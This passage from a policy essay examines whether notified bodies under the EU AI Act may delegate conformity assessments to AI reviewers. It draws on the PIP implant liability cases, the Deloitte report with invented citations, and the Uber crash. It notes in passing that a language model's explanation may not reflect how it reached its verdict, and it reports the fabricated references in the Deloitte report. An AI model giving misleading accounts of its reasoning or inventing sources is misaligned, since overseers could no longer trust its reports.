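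The AI Act doesn't define subcontracting, and no court or authority appears to have ruled on whether renting an AI model counts. A notified body could argue that it does the task itself with a tool, just as a laboratory doesn't subcontract its measurements to the company that made its scales. However, scales only give a weight, while an AI reviewer may report that the bias test is adequate, which is the kind of finding a notified body would otherwise pay an expert for.

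If the supplier of the model did count as a subcontractor, most commercial models would probably be off limits. The supplier would have to meet the rules on independence, which exclude companies involved in developing high-risk AI systems, and be established in the EU. It's unlikely that legislators intended this, since they could have banned the use of such models directly. The more plausible reading depends on who does the work:

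- A notified body that rents a model, writes the instructions and checks the findings is using a tool.
- A notified body that sends the pump's file to a company and gets back a finished assessment has subcontracted it, even if that company used only AI to produce it.
- A hosted service with criteria and instructions written by the vendor falls somewhere in between. The more of the judgement the vendor has built into the service, the stronger the case for treating it as a subcontractor.

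In a doubtful case, the body can ask for the provider's agreement and inform the authority anyway. This takes little effort, but it wouldn't help if the vendor turned out to be a subcontractor that couldn't meet Article 31.

Confidentiality depends less on who takes the decision or answers for it. The text of Article 31 in Springlex's *Article 31 Requirements relating to notified bodies* requires procedures to keep information confidential among staff, subcontractors and "any associated body". UKAS and DAkkS suggest processing data locally or using technical safeguards to prevent anyone from training a model on a customer's files.

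The new inspection standard largely avoids the problem of definition. Its section on subcontracting now covers all "externally provided products and services", which would include a rented model. The inspection body must set criteria for choosing suppliers, monitor their performance and make sure that what they provide meets the body's requirements before using it. The body may let an outsider perform part of the inspection itself only in exceptional circumstances, and must tell the client in advance so that the client can object. The body remains responsible for the result.

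### When the provider decides about its own product

The provider of the CV tool is free to delegate to an AI reviewer. It assesses itself under internal control, needs no accreditation and doesn't have to notify anyone that it uses an AI reviewer. It must sign an EU declaration of conformity that gives the signatory's name and function. But the AI Act doesn't require that person to understand the assessment, to have read the file or to be independent of the sales department. A company that releases a new version every fortnight could have an AI reviewer check each one and fill in the declaration, so that a manager only has to sign it.

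The provider assumes responsibility for the tool's compliance by drawing up the declaration. If the tool marks women down, the provider can't use the AI reviewer's approval as a defence. It risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower if it is a small company. It might try to recover some of this from the AI reviewer's vendor, but software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at roughly the fees paid. A provider that pays €20,000 a year for its AI reviewer would then bear nearly all of the loss.

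The limit on delegation is therefore weakest where there is no outside assessor. The ban protects the meaning of an independent certificate, and the CV tool doesn't have one. Buyers who see the required CE mark on the tool may not know that it has no independent certificate.

American states have considered using outside auditors. California's Assembly Bill 1405, introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol in a public state register and would let people report misconduct by auditors. The register would show who is responsible for an audit, but wouldn't by itself show how much of the audit a program did.

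The original version of Senate Bill 813, from the same year, went further. It would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI systems, and it would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm. Under such a law, a false approval would let a defective product onto the market and also make it harder for the people it harms to win compensation. That strengthens the case for having a person examine each certificate properly.

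### Who paid for the faulty breast implants?

Nobody appears to have sued an assessment body over a decision made with AI. The best-known case about a notified body's liability concerns breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), whose quality system had been approved by TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. In 2010 French authorities discovered that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone described in its documents. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received the implants, and because PIP went bankrupt, many of them sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland.

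One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany for €40,000. It had visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. She argued that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. The German court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the medical-device law required of a notified body.

The Court of Justice ruled in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all necessary steps to find out. National law determined whether patients could claim compensation if it failed to do so. The German Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim that June because there had been no such evidence. In 2020, in another case over PIP implants, the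 German court accepted that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients.

French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed this in 2015, and France's highest court overturned the reversal in 2018. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that the company had been negligent. Women in France could therefore win their claims even though a woman in Germany had lost hers over the same certificates, and some waited more than a decade to learn whether they could.

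An AI reviewer reading PIP's technical documentation would probably have approved it too, because the documents described the right silicone. The reviewer would have been more useful with access to the invoices. A program can easily compare the amount of medical silicone a company buys with the number of implants it sells, which is tedious for a person to do.

Using AI could also change when a notified body counts as having evidence of a problem. Suppose an AI reviewer reads all forty files from the pump manufacturer and notes on page 60 of its report that two pumps with different motors share one test report. Nobody reads page 60, and one of the pumps later injures a child. The family's lawyers could argue that the notified body had evidence of a problem and did nothing. Without the AI reviewer, nobody would have opened the second file, and the body could have said it had no reason for suspicion.

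That could discourage bodies from using AI to read everything or from keeping the reports, and neither outcome would help patients. A better response is to make a named assessor deal with every finding above a certain level of seriousness, and to have the AI read only as many files as the assessors can follow up.

### Paying for mistakes that come all at once

The new inspection standard requires an inspection body to analyse the risks of its work, assess the liabilities that could follow and set its insurance or reserves accordingly. The 2012 edition required only that the body have adequate provision for liabilities. NATA classes this as a major change.

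An AI reviewer makes this calculation harder. Suppose a body wrongly approves 20 products a year, each with a 5 per cent chance of leading to a €2 million claim. If the products' faults are unrelated, the body can expect one claim a year on average and will hardly ever face more than four. If instead all 20 share a fault that the AI reviewer always misses, and that fault has a 5 per cent chance of proving harmful, there will be no claims in most years but 20 in a bad one, totalling €40 million. The average cost is €2 million a year in both cases, so a body that looked only at the average could be badly underinsured.

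A body that can't pay also leaves its victims without compensation, as PIP did. An insurer therefore has reason to ask which model the body uses, how the body tested it and how many other clients use the same one.

### Deloitte's refund

An Australian case shows what a client may recover when a report is faulty, though it involved consulting work rather than accredited assessment. The government's employment department paid Deloitte about 440,000 Australian dollars to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations, and published the report in 2025. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

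Deloitte issued a corrected version that October, in which it disclosed for the first time that the team had used a language model, GPT-4o. It also agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. Deloitte didn't publicly confirm that the AI had caused the errors, and the department said the report's substance and recommendations hadn't changed.

The firm that signed the report remained responsible, as the ISO standards would also require, and the model's supplier played no part in the settlement. Because the first version of the report didn't mention AI, the department had to rely on an outsider to check the footnotes. Disclosure in advance would have given it a reason to check them itself. The consequences were also mild. A partial refund may satisfy the department, but it does nothing for a jobseeker who loses benefits because a review missed a fault in the system. An assessment body that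 risks only part of its fee has little financial reason to pay for careful checking.

### Does a human decision add anything?

Under existing law, a notified body is a legal person with insurance, and the family of an injured child could sue it whether an assessor or a program had approved the pump. The women with PIP implants sued TÜV Rheinland rather than the auditors who had visited the factory. People often defend the ban on delegated decisions by arguing that somebody has to answer for the result, but if compensation were the only purpose, it would hardly matter who had decided.

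A better reason is that a person can go beyond the procedure. The Court of Justice expected a notified body to act when something looked wrong, for example by visiting the factory unannounced. An AI reviewer can flag a suspicious invoice, but somebody with authority has to order the visit, pay for it and deal with an angry client. A person can also explain under questioning why they approved the pump, and may lose their job if the reasons were bad. A language model can also give an explanation, but that explanation may have little to do with how the model reached its verdict, and the threat of dismissal doesn't make the model more careful.

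These reasons hold only if the person really decides. Ben Green objects that a human overseer can take the blame for an algorithm without being able to correct it, and his objection applies strongly to someone who only signs. If each of the 400 documents in the pump's file takes ten minutes to read, the whole file takes about 67 hours. An assessor who has one hour before signing can read six documents and has to trust the AI reviewer on the other 394. If the pump then overdoses a child, investigators will find that assessor's name on the certificate.

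In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's software had failed to identify her correctly, Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking, and the safety driver had been looking at her phone. US accident investigators blamed the driver's inattention but also criticised Uber's safety culture and poor supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame because she had the power to brake, but Uber had given her the dull task of watching a machine that was nearly always right, which people are known to do badly.

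The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for an accident as the front of a car absorbs the impact. An assessor who signs certificates under time pressure could easily become one.

This is a strong objection to nominal signatures but a weaker one to the ban itself. An assessment body has two honest options. It can give the assessor enough time, access to the evidence and the power to refuse without having to justify the delay to a sales manager. Or it can admit that the program decides, publish the program's error rate and hold the managers who chose it responsible. Accredited bodies are not currently allowed to take the second option, and for the insulin pump that seems right. For a small change to a label, openly letting the program decide might well be safer than a signature that everyone mistakes for a check.

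A body that plants faults in files to monitor its AI reviewer can use the same files to check whether the assessor's signature adds protection. If the AI reviewer passes ten of these files and the assessor signs all ten, the signature adds none. The assessor may be careless, but if three colleagues with the same workload do the same, the workload is the more likely cause.

In that case, responsibility should lie with whoever sets the workload. The new inspection standard is a starting point because it requires technical managers with overall authority and responsibility for inspections, monitoring and access to the necessary resources. Those managers can decide how many files an assessor signs in a week and whether to keep using an AI reviewer that has failed its tests. A regulator investigating a wrongly approved pump should therefore ask what they decided as well as who signed the certificate.
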